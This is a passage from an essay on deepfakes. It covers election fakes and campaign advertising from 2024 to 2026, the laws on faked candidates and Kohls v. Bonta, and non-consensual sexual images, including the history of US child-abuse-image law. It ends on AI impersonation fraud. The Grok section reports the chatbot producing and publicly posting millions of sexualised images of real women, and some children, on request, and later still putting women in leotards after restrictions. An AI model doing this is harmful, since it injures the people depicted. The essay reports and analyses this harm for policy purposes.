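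The two researchers found no intention to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases on the list. In Venezuela, journalists used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. At public events, a Californian candidate with laryngitis used a cloned voice to read out what he typed. The list also included chatbots that gave voters wrong answers, so not every entry was a deepfake. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, the researchers estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring an actor or a Photoshop expert. None of the estimates exceeded a few hundred dollars.

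Other counts were also low. The German Marshall Fund's list of election deepfakes, which began in September 2023, had 133 entries. The Alan Turing Institute in London identified 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes during the 2024 British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. It found no evidence that any of these cases had changed an election result.

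A fake in Slovakia came closest to Chesney and Citron's scenario. Two days before the September 2023 election, a faked recording circulated in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Slovak law bans campaigning just before an election, which made the recording harder to rebut. His party came second. The polls had been close, and nobody knows how many voters heard the recording or changed their minds because of it, so it is only a possible case of a fake swaying an election.

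The best-known American fake was a January 2024 robocall in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. A street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for a dollar, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant who ordered it $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury later acquitted him of the criminal charges. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that an impersonator could have recorded the same message, and that the rules the commission applied did not depend on AI.

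Most of the false material came from older methods. The News Literacy Project, an American educational charity, found that "cheap fakes", made without AI, were seven times as common as AI-generated content in the misinformation it documented about the American election. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes. Somebody slowed down a recording of Kamala Harris to make her sound as if she was slurring her words. In India, somebody cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory.

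Some misleading pictures had not been altered, a problem Campbell had already described in 2014. The BBC and many social media users illustrated a campaign for Nigerian schoolgirls kidnapped by Boko Haram with Ami Vitale's photographs of girls in Guinea-Bissau. Propagandists passed off Ron Haviv's pictures of the Bosnian war of 1992 as scenes from Ukraine. Rules about altered photographs miss this kind of deception because only the caption is false. World Press Photo's analysts could compare Haviv's picture with his negative and find no alteration.

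Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that the problem was demand, because people look for claims that suit what they already think, and a crude fake satisfies them as well as a deepfake does. The Brookings writers thought this went too far. They agreed that the worst predictions had failed, but said there was too little data to conclude that AI had no effect. That seems right, since lists compiled from news reports miss whatever circulated in private messages and don't show what effect each fake had. Still, the small number of fakes on these lists is strong evidence against the forecast that there would be a great many.

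### 2025 and 2026

Politicians published many of the fakes that followed. In Virginia, a candidate for lieutenant governor staged a debate with an AI version of his opponent, Ghazala Hashmi, after she refused to debate him. Andrew Cuomo briefly posted a deepfake advertisement against Zohran Mamdani in the race for mayor of New York. Utah's lieutenant governor warned voters about an AI-generated image of false results posted before the polls closed (Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025)). A few days before Ireland's presidential election, a deepfake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race.

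There was far more AI-made advertising in the 2026 American midterms. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found 33 advertisements made at least partly with AI in its first report in May. By early September it had found at least 164, with just under $80 million spent on them (Wesleyan Media Project (2026), *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*). By 11 October the count was 220 and the spending $137 million, compared with less than $50,000 in the whole 2024 campaign (Rogelberg (2026), *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). Total spending reached $187 million, and about 90 per cent of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans (Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

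The group calls its figures an undercount. It found advertisements through news reports, by searching for AI disclaimers and by watching for AI visuals, so it could easily miss a skilful fake that nobody mentioned. More than 70 per cent of the advertisements it had found by October carried no disclaimer. The true share is probably higher, because a disclaimer makes an advertisement easier to find. The total includes harmless advertisements as well as deceptive ones. Some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake.

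Others showed fabricated footage of an opponent speaking. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was a frequent target. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a video, labelled "AI-generated", in which a computer-altered Talarico calls radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat (Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026)). His opponent, Ken Paxton, ran an advertisement in which a generated Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented speech about God and gender.

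Talarico won his election, as did Hashmi, Mamdani and Connolly. After the Republicans' heavy losses, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the advertisements had not swayed voters and that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning to use AI. But these wins are weak evidence that deepfakes have no effect, because campaigns tend to attack the candidates they fear most, who are often the ones about to win. Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes.

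Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan group, told Rogelberg that voters can be influenced by an advertisement they recognise as AI. During the 2024 campaign, the political scientist Daniel Schiff told PolitiFact that deepfakes seemed quite effective at stirring hostility between parties and leaving a lasting false impression of a candidate. This kind of influence is closer to a cartoonist's than to the deception the forecasters described, because the Talarico advertisement can work even if nobody thinks he really used a crayon.

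Wars have produced many fakes too. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, a deepfake of Volodymyr Zelensky circulated, but his head sat off-centre on his neck and its skin did not match. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, BBC Verify found that the three most viewed fake videos had drawn more than 100 million views between them. The SalamPix pictures of early 2026 got past several agencies' picture desks. Fakers have become better at reaching people, although view counts don't show how many viewers believed what they saw. Some influence operations have also stopped relying on pictures. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 stories in real news outlets.

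### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron's second forecast, known as the liar's dividend, requires only that people know good fakes exist. Kapoor and Narayanan, who doubt most of the alarm about misinformation, accept the liar's dividend as a real danger.

Some people have tried to discredit real photographs and recordings by suggesting they could be fake. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at an airport in Detroit was AI-generated. Reporters and thousands of supporters had been there, and many had their own pictures. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers told a California court that Elon Musk could not vouch for recordings of his own statements because famous people are targets of deepfakes. The judge called the argument deeply troubling and ordered him to testify.

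The best evidence on whether the tactic works comes from five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno. They told participants about real scandals involving politicians, in some cases followed by the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back support when participants had read about the scandal, but not when they had watched a video of it.

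For video, the dividend had not appeared when the researchers ran the experiments between 2020 and 2022. Most people had not yet seen a convincing generated video, so the result may not hold now. Repeating the video experiment would be one of the cheapest ways to find out whether trust in recordings has changed. The text result shows that a politician could benefit from crying "fake" even without deepfakes. Detection figures of around 60 per cent make the tactic easier to use, because a viewer who distrusts her own eyes cannot contradict the liar by looking.

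### Laws on faked candidates

Legislators' fear of faked pictures of candidates also has an early precedent. In 1950, opponents of Senator Millard Tydings of Maryland distributed a tabloid with a composite photograph that seemed to show him listening closely to Earl Browder, the former leader of the American Communist Party. Tydings lost the election, and a Senate inquiry condemned the tabloid. The picture's share in his defeat is unknown because he had other troubles that year, including Senator Joseph McCarthy's campaign against him. The caption truthfully described the picture as a composite, but the picture still misled people, as P&G's did despite its accurate notice that the lashes were enhanced in post-production.

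In the late 1990s California passed a law that closely fits the Tydings photograph. It applies when someone superimposes a candidate's image on a picture of other people, or other people's images on a picture of the candidate, and publishes the result in campaign material with actual malice, meaning that they knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The publisher can avoid liability by printing a notice that the picture is not an accurate representation of fact, but a single word such as "composite" in the caption would not be enough. An AI-generated picture may contain no superimposed image, so a forger could create the same meeting with Browder from a typed description and fall outside the law's wording. The state broadened the law in 2019 to cover deepfakes and passed two stricter ones in 2024.

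| Law | Trigger | Duty | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, late 1990s | Someone superimposed a candidate's image on a picture of others, or the reverse | Print a notice that the picture is not accurate | The legislature broadened it in 2019 |
| Texas, 2019 | Someone published a deepfake meant to harm a candidate or influence the result in the last 30 days before an election | Do not publish it | The ban does not reach advertisements published earlier in a campaign |
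| California's AB 2839, 2024 | Someone distributed deceptive media likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in the result, within 120 days before an election | Do not distribute it; label satire | A federal judge struck it down in August 2025 |
| California's AB 2655, 2024 | A large platform carried deceptive media about a candidate | Block it | The same judge found that federal law overrode it |

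AB 2839 also applied to some material for 60 days after an election, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. It let anyone who received a deceptive video sue for damages. Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, filed a legal challenge on the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws. He had published a parody campaign film, labelled as such, in which an AI clone of Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". AB 2839 allowed satire only with a disclaimer in a prescribed format, and his lawyers said the disclaimer was too large to fit on his videos (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024)).

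Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California first blocked AB 2839 in October 2024. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), he accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. But he found that the law punished fakes that hurt a candidate and not those that flattered one, which is viewpoint discrimination. It also treated broadcasters and candidates more leniently than ordinary speakers. Such a law survives only if no less restrictive means would achieve the state's goal, and Mendez thought the state could have relied on rebuttal and fact-checking. He also found the law too vague for a speaker to know what it forbade.

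Mendez rejected AB 2655 on different grounds, ruling that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post (MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*). California has appealed, and X and the other companies filed their reply in March 2026. A narrower California rule requiring candidates and political committees to disclose their use of AI in advertisements survived the first injunction (Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024)).

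At least 29 American states now restrict AI in campaign advertising. No federal law requires disclosure, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (June 2026). Texas's ban covers only the 30 days before an election, so it did not apply when a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI advertisements mocking Talarico almost six months before the vote, PolitiFact reported. A Texas bill that would have required disclosure at any time passed the state House in 2025 but stalled in the state Senate, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

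The legislators who wrote these rules had in mind a forger who deceives voters with a fake released just before an election. Restricting fakes only in a short window before the vote makes sense against that tactic, since a late fake leaves no time to respond. It does much less against a party committee that labels its deepfake, runs it for months and can afford to show it to millions of voters.

### Do the alarms simply recur?

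Habgood-Coote thinks the doubters are right for a deeper reason than the counts. He argues mainly against the philosopher Regina Rini, who called recordings an "epistemic backstop". The risk of being contradicted by a recording discourages people from lying about public events, even if nobody plays it. According to Rini, this works because viewers see the event for themselves and needn't trust whoever held the camera. Deepfakes would force them to trust the camera operator, just as they have to trust someone who describes an event.

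Habgood-Coote replied that viewers had always relied on other people. Someone who reads a thermometer depends on those who designed and calibrated it, and someone who looks at a news photograph depends on a profession that punishes faking. On this view, what people can learn from pictures depends on how well the profession's norms are kept, and they have often been kept badly. An editor of a photography magazine wrote in 1898 that "Everybody 'fakes'", and American newspapers went on printing composites into the 1920s and beyond. Trust grew after journalists made "faker" an insult and newspaper photographers took up the same standard. If widespread faking were enough to destroy knowledge from pictures, he argued, it would have done so long ago. He saw deepfakes as another breach of norms that had never been fully kept. The outcome at the agencies fits his account. Reuters withdrew Hajj's pictures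 in 2006, so readers could go on using its others.

Others reply that a difference of degree can still be disastrous. The philosopher Don Fallis argued in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes reduce the amount of information a video carries. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1 politician in 100 takes bribes, that real videos surface of 10 per cent of those who do, and that convincing fakes surface of 0.1 per cent of those who don't. A politician who appears in such a video is then about 50 per cent likely to be guilty. If fakes become ten times as common and nothing else changes, the chance drops to about 9 per cent.

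But the calculation treats every video alike. A video is much less likely to be fake if an agency that has the original file published it, and such a video keeps most of its value as evidence. Fallis can therefore be right about anonymous clips while Habgood-Coote is right about pictures from people who would lose their jobs for faking them. However, more of what people see now comes from strangers, and an agency that buys pictures through a chain of suppliers may be little better than the public at telling whether they are real.

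Chesney and Citron, and later Nina Schick in her book *Deepfakes* (2020), put more weight on who can make a fake. Forgers once needed a darkroom, a studio or at least some skill. Habgood-Coote answered in 2023 that this was still largely true, because convincing deepfakes needed many pictures of the target, powerful computers and often a skilled impersonator. That was accurate for the tools of 2022, but people can now make pictures and video by typing a sentence, so his examples of clumsy fakes are now weak evidence of what a forger can do.

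The 2024 counts and the shape of the long decline in trust support Habgood-Coote. The detection studies and the jump in AI advertising support his critics, because realistic fakes did become cheap and common. No evidence so far shows that these fakes decided an election. The seven-to-one ratio of cheap fakes to AI content may not hold in later elections, since it comes from a year when American campaigns spent almost nothing on AI advertisements.

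The fact that the alarm keeps recurring is also weaker evidence against it than it looks, because people may avert a harm by heeding the warning, as with the ozone layer. Habgood-Coote's own history suggests that this happened at newspapers. Critics objected to faking, journalists made it shameful, and editors began to dismiss people for it. AP wrote its rule in 1990, during the panic over digital retouching.

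That remedy worked on people whose living depended on being believed. It works much less well on campaign committees, because their supporters may enjoy the fake and because, in most of the 2026 races, the committees faced no penalty worse than a fact-check.

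## Sexual images and fraud

Years before deepfakes of politicians became common, people were using the technology to make pornography of women without their consent. In 2019 Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that tracked such videos, found 14,678 deepfakes online and classed 96 per cent of them as non-consensual pornography. The people who wrote newsroom bans, advertising codes and label laws were not thinking of this harm, or of frauds in which criminals imitate a victim's relative or boss. The US Congress foresaw part of the problem when it banned computer-made sexual images of children in 1996, but the Supreme Court struck the ban down in 2002.

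### Faked sexual pictures of adults

Faked sexual images are nearly as old as photography. In 1862 forgers in Rome put the head of Maria Sophia, the deposed queen of Naples, on photographs of a nude model. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes a progression from darkroom composites to Photoshop and then to AI, with each step requiring less skill. The word "deepfake" comes from the username of a Reddit user who posted pornographic videos with actresses' faces swapped in, starting in 2017. In February 2018 Reddit banned the group that had formed around him, but a site called MrDeepfakes soon took its place. At its peak in 2023, the site hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, according to the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

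Victims describe harm that does not depend on anyone being fooled. The law professor Clare McGlynn and her colleagues interviewed 75 victims of image-based sexual abuse, which includes leaked genuine pictures. The victims described isolation, broken relationships and a lasting sense of threat. People who post the pictures often add the woman's name or other details, which strangers use to harass or stalk her. Even an accurate disclosure label would do almost nothing for her.

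### Grok, December 2025 to March 2026

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the platform, to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and over 4.4 million in the nine days that began with it.

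Researchers have since made three counts of how many of Grok's images were sexual.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Images that most likely sexualised women | At least 41 per cent of 4.4 million, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group | 29 December to about 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65 per cent of 4.6 million, or 3 million |
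| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations in which Grok made a sexualised picture of a real person without consent | About 3 per cent of 50,000 conversations with a generated image |

The January totals count pictures that looked sexual, which is a broader category than abuse. The campaign group counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, so its total would include the picture of Musk in a bikini. Neither the group nor the newspaper established who was in each picture or whether they had agreed, and one woman may appear in hundreds. X's owner sued the campaign group in 2023 over an earlier study, although a court dismissed the case, so neither is neutral about the other. But the newspaper used different data and a narrower definition and still found well over a million sexual pictures.

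The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on few pictures. The group found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 and extrapolated to a total of about 23,000. Even if the group classified every picture correctly, sampling error means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January. It restricted the feature further on 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, and said users could no longer prompt Grok's public account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make such pictures in private.

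Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, measured the abuse that remained on X. They collected about two million public conversations with Grok, picked out those in which it had generated an image, and used an AI model and human reviewers to find the abusive ones. They found about 1,500, spread across all five weeks. The fall from 41 per cent to 3 per cent is partly due to definitions, because the later study counted conversations and applied a stricter test. Images in another 1,436 conversations would not load, and X may have removed some of these because they were abusive. Even so, definitions alone are unlikely to explain such a large fall. X seems to have sharply cut the abuse on its public feed within weeks by changing what its own tool would do.

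The study also found that 86 per cent of the abusive Grok conversations had a single target, and 81 per cent of the targets looked female. Content creators made up 25 per cent of the targets, celebrities 24 per cent and private individuals 23 per cent. By contrast, the forgers of 1862 chose a queen, and one large forum that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied still allows only fakes of people with some claim to fame.

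### Laws on faked sexual pictures

American states began passing laws against "revenge porn", the publication of a former partner's intimate pictures, in the early 2010s. By 2023, 48 states had some law on image-based sexual abuse, but bills in Congress kept failing. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate pictures of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also gave platforms a year to set up a way to request removal. Platforms must take down a picture, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of receiving a valid request. According to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, this duty applies to sites and apps that host users' content, with civil penalties of $53,088 per violation.

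This removal duty resembles a news agency's kill notice, except that the person in the picture sends it and the recipient must obey by law. There is some evidence that legal force matters. In 2024 the researcher Li Qiwei and colleagues reported test pictures to X, as Fontana and colleagues recount. X removed none of the pictures reported as non-consensual nudity within three weeks, but quickly removed those reported as copyright infringement, for which American law already had a removal procedure. Before the Act passed, groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that a platform with 48 hours to decide will delete lawful pictures instead of checking them. Somebody could exploit this to remove an embarrassing but legitimate photograph.

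The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal duty. Shortly before the deadline, it reminded Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X to comply, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). Enforcement began on 19 May 2026, and the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints. It then wrote to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a nude one. The FTC told them that they appeared to be breaking the law because they had no process for removal requests, though according to its template for the letters, it had made no formal finding against them.

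The complaint in those letters is odd because the obvious objection to a nudify company is its product, while the law's platform duty concerns hosting. A company could in principle answer the FTC by adding a complaints form. Most victims would have no reason to use the form, because the person who made the picture will have posted it elsewhere or sent it to classmates.

Early evidence on deterrence is discouraging. MrDeepfakes closed within a week of the House of Representatives passing the Act in April 2025, after a service provider dropped it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted weekly posts on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. They estimated what would have happened anyway using a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other pornographic categories on the same site chosen to match the deepfake section's earlier trend. On every site, deepfake posting stayed level with that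 estimate or rose above it.

The study cannot separate the effect of the Act from that of the closure, and posters who moved over from MrDeepfakes would raise the counts on other sites even if the total had fallen. On one site the rise began before either event. The data also end more than seven months before platforms had to remove anything, so they test the threat of prosecution, which apparently deterred few people, but not the removal duty.

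Britain has gone further against individuals. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share faked intimate pictures, and a 2025 law made it a crime to create or request one without the consent of the person shown. The 2023 act also requires platforms to assess the risk that their users will see illegal content. Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the act, has sent formal demands for information to two of the three sites in the Princeton study.

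An EU directive of 2024 requires member states to criminalise the publication of faked sexual pictures by June 2027. After the Grok episode, the European Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large platforms. The EU has also decided to ban nudifier apps through changes to its AI Act, reportedly from December 2026 (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026). The ban applies to the apps themselves, which the American removal duty does not cover.

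### Congress's forecast of 1996

The warnings about trust in photographs rarely included a date or explained how the harm would happen. Congress's warning about sexual images of children did explain how, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1995* (1996), gives the details. At the time, federal law covered only pictures made using a real child, and prosecutors had to prove that a real child was involved.

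Kevin Di Gregory of the Justice Department told the committee that people who abuse children had long doctored pictures by hand, but careful inspection used to expose the fakes. Soon, he said, an offender would need only a cheap computer, ordinary software and "a photograph of a neighbor's child". The committee added that suitable software already cost as little as $50, and cited a man in Canada convicted of altering innocent pictures from catalogues.

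The committee expected three kinds of harm. A faked picture of a recognisable child could distress that child for years. Abusers could use any realistic picture, including one of a child who did not exist, to stimulate their own desires or to persuade a real child that abuse was normal. And once fakes were good enough, anyone caught with real pictures could claim they were computer-made.

The defence had already tried the last of these in a 1993 trial over pictures imported by computer, arguing that software could make an adult look like a child and that prosecutors had to rule this out for every picture. Prosecutors won partly by bringing to court the original magazines from which some of the pictures had been scanned. Like World Press Photo's analysts, they could compare the files with earlier versions. Di Gregory warned that this would not work for new pictures, which would never have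 existed in print.

Congress therefore banned any sexually explicit picture that "is, or appears to be" of a minor, whether a camera or a computer had produced it. A separate clause covered pictures altered to show an identifiable minor. Senator Joe Biden, who supported the bill, had proposed a provision of that kind in case courts struck down the broader ban. He warned that they might, because earlier Supreme Court rulings on child pornography rested on the harm done to children in making it. The Harvard scholar Frederick Schauer had told the committee that the broad version was unconstitutional under existing law, and at least 14 other constitutional scholars shared his doubts. The majority replied that when the Court decided its leading case, in 1982, nobody could make a fake that passed for a photograph.

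### What the Supreme Court decided

The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult film industry, challenged the ban. Four federal appeals courts upheld it in other cases, but a fifth sided with the association, and the Supreme Court did too in April 2002. The opinions in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, available on FindLaw, address most of the committee's arguments one by one.

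Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, reasoned that the state may ban pictures of real abuse whatever their artistic merit, because making them is a crime and each new copy injures the child again. A wholly computer-made picture, he wrote, "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". The government argued that such pictures tempt offenders, but Kennedy held that the state cannot ban speech merely because it tends to encourage crime. The government also argued that abusers would show the pictures to children. Kennedy thought this did not justify a ban, since abusers could misuse sweets and video games too.

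Kennedy had more trouble with the difficulty of proof. The government wanted to ban fakes so that offenders with real pictures could not claim they were fake. He answered that banning lawful speech to stop unlawful speech "turns the First Amendment upside down". He also doubted that fakes would sustain the trade in real pictures, because few people would risk prison for abusing a child if a computer could make a substitute.

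The breadth of the ban made Kennedy's task easier. It applied to adult actors who looked young, and he argued that it could reach serious films, including versions of *Romeo and Juliet*. Defendants charged with distribution could avoid conviction by showing that all the performers were adults. The law gave no such defence for computer-made pictures or to people charged with possession, so a defendant might prove that no child had been involved and still go to prison.

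Chief Justice William Rehnquist dissented. He thought the courts should defer to Congress's finding that technology would soon make the existing law almost impossible to enforce. He added that the ban did not seem to have deterred directors, since *Traffic* and *American Beauty* had won Academy Awards while it was in force. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with the majority that the ban on young-looking adults was too broad, but would have kept the ban on computer-generated images of children.

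Justice Clarence Thomas voted with the majority, and his reasoning looks stronger now. He noted that the government could not name a single defendant who had won an acquittal by claiming that real pictures were computer-made. But if technology one day made real cases impossible to prove, he thought Congress should be free to pass a narrower law. The majority did not decide whether a better defence for the accused could save such a law. In *Child Pornography Produced Without an Actual Child* (2003), Henry Cohen, a lawyer with Congress's research service, called this the only route the Court had explicitly left open. The clause on altered pictures of real children stayed in force because nobody had challenged it.

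### The law of 2003

Congress took that route in the PROTECT Act of April 2003. Prosecutors can now rely on a computer image that an ordinary viewer would take for a real child. Defendants can avoid conviction by showing that nobody used an actual child to make the image, unless it is an altered picture of an identifiable child. The Act also made obscene pictures of children an offence even if the child does not exist, since obscenity has never had constitutional protection.

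The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The PROTECT Act of 2003* (2003) supplies the evidence that Thomas had found missing. It reports that since the ruling, defendants had consistently claimed that their pictures might be computer-made. One court had acquitted a man over some of his pictures, and two had let defendants withdraw guilty pleas. Prosecutors around the country had told the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which helps to identify victims, that they would drop cases if it could not identify the children. The defence threatened prosecutions well before computer-made pictures were common, because the ruling had made it matter whether a picture showed a real child.

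In the same report, however, the committee found that disguising a picture of a real child was cheap but predicted that making a realistic one from nothing would remain "prohibitively expensive" for the foreseeable future. The forecast held for about 19 years, until image generators reached the public in 2022. It was a good forecast by ordinary standards, and a law based on it would have seemed sensible until shortly before it failed.

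The 2003 defence has the same weakness that Kennedy pointed out in the earlier one. Someone who only received a picture may have no way of showing how it was made. This problem rarely came up in 2003, because nearly all such pictures were real, but it matters more now that many are not.

### AI-generated abuse images since 2023

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, has monitored AI-generated material since early 2023 (Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026)). Its 2025 figures show three very different growth rates, depending on the measure.

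| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images and videos | About 7,000 (calculated from the change) | 8,029 | Up 14 per cent |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | Up 154 per cent |
| AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,443 | More than 260 times as many |

The total comes from the Internet Watch Foundation's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026), and the number of reports from its *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The number of videos comes from YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) and The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), which gives 3,440. If the foundation counted the same way in both years, still images fell by about a third while videos rose from almost none to thousands. Still images had become easy to make by 2024,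 and videos became easy to make the next year. About two-thirds of the videos were in the most serious category in British law.

These counts cover only what one charity found. Analysts also have to judge whether a picture is AI-generated, and Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews that investigators find this increasingly hard. When an analyst mistakes a fake for a photograph, the AI count comes out too low and the other count too high.

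The charity confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse images of all kinds in 2025, up from 291,730, and about 0.16 per cent of them included AI material. There is no sign yet that fakes are driving real pictures out of the market, as Kennedy guessed they would, although the rise in confirmed reports may also reflect more searching. The 2003 committee gave a better account, arguing that substitution was unlikely because offenders mostly abuse children first and photograph the abuse as a by-product, so a supply of fakes does not remove the motive.

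The closest match to Di Gregory's example of the neighbour's child is in figures from Report Remove, a British service through which under-18s can report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of pictures that the children believed were faked, more than the 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Not all of these involved AI, and the rise may partly reflect more children hearing of the service. But each report concerned a picture of an identifiable child, and Biden wanted such pictures covered even if the rest of the law fell.

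The forecast was right about the pictures, but about 27 years early for those made without a source photograph. Its prediction of trouble in court came true sooner. The committee relied most on the claim that synthetic pictures lead people to abuse more children, which remains unsettled because nobody has a count of abuse that could isolate their effect. Being early weakened the government's defence of the ban in 2002, when it could cite neither acquittals nor a flood of pictures, and it lost. Had Congress confined the ban to realistic computer-made images and given defendants a full defence, as it did a year later, the Court might well have let it stand.

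The 1996 ban was still better suited to new technology than the retouching laws in one respect. It depended on how a picture looked, so it would have covered AI-generated pictures without amendment. Norway's label law, passed 25 years later, does not cover them.

### Impersonation fraud

Fraudsters impersonated people long before they could clone a voice, but AI makes the imitation more convincing and sometimes lets them do it live. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about US$25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues.

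The best official figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which first counted AI separately in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land. Total losses were $20.9 billion from just over a million complaints, so AI featured in about 2 per cent of complaints and 4 per cent of losses. The average AI-related loss was about $40,000, roughly double the average for all complaints. The 2026 figures are not out, so there is no trend to report yet.

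Those totals include much more than cloned voices. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists the FBI's examples, which include fake social media profiles, fake identity documents, and videos of public figures or relatives. Investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million. If the FBI puts each loss in one category, that leaves about $261 million for everything else, including all scams that imitate a grandchild or a boss. Older forms of impersonation cost far more. Business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a colleague or supplier by email, cost $3 billion in 2025, and impersonation of government officials cost $797.9 million, according to IC3.

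The FBI said its AI figures might be too low, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a trade article, calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". This is plausible because a victim who never realised that a voice was synthetic has no reason to mention AI, and the better the clone, the less likely she is to notice. Many victims also never complain to the FBI.

But the count could also be too high as a measure of deception by AI. A complaint can refer to AI because the fraudster promised profits from an "AI trading system" that did not exist, a lie that can be told without using AI. Press accounts disagree about what the figure means. PPC Land describes losses from schemes "referencing AI", while iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* writes that the FBI had confirmed the AI in the investment cases. A complaint form can record what a victim believes, but confirming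 it would take an investigation. The $893 million is best read as the losses of people who thought AI was involved. The losses are real, but nobody knows whether AI added to them or merely replaced forged emails that would have worked.

### Why the older rules missed these harms

The retouching rules bind people who publish for a living. Reuters could drop the photographer Adnan Hajj, and the British regulator could embarrass L'Oréal, because Hajj and L'Oréal depended on being believed or on selling something under their own names. A man who asks a chatbot to undress a colleague has no editor to drop him and no advertisements to regulate. A fraudster on a video call wants only the victim to see the image, so regulators can't find it and competitors can't complain about it.

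Newsroom bans protect readers, advertising law protects buyers, and label laws protect viewers, but a faked sexual picture injures the woman it shows, even if everyone who looks at it knows it is false. The old proposal that came closest to addressing this harm was the American bill of 1912 on edited photographs, which applied when the subject had not consented. The Take It Down Act also depends on consent. The 1912 bill would have covered many harmless pictures too, which is perhaps why no law of that kind passed until the harm was obvious.

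Fraud is different because the law already covered it. Deceiving someone out of money is a crime whatever the means, so legislatures did not have to foresee voice cloning. The difficulty is catching offenders, many of whom are abroad or leave little trace.

The remaining explanation is the work involved. When a convincing fake took hours of skilled work, few people made one to humiliate an acquaintance, and legislators could leave the matter to the general law. The $50 programs of 1996 let patient people make fakes, but the numbers stayed modest for two decades. Grok's output shows what happens when the work disappears as well. The law was the same on 30 December 2025 as on 8 January 2026, and X's users were largely the same, yet Grok produced about 14 times as many images in the second nine days as in the first. Ease was not the only cause, because Musk's own post drew attention to the feature.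 Grok also both made and published the pictures, so users no longer needed a separate tool or a forum willing to host the result.

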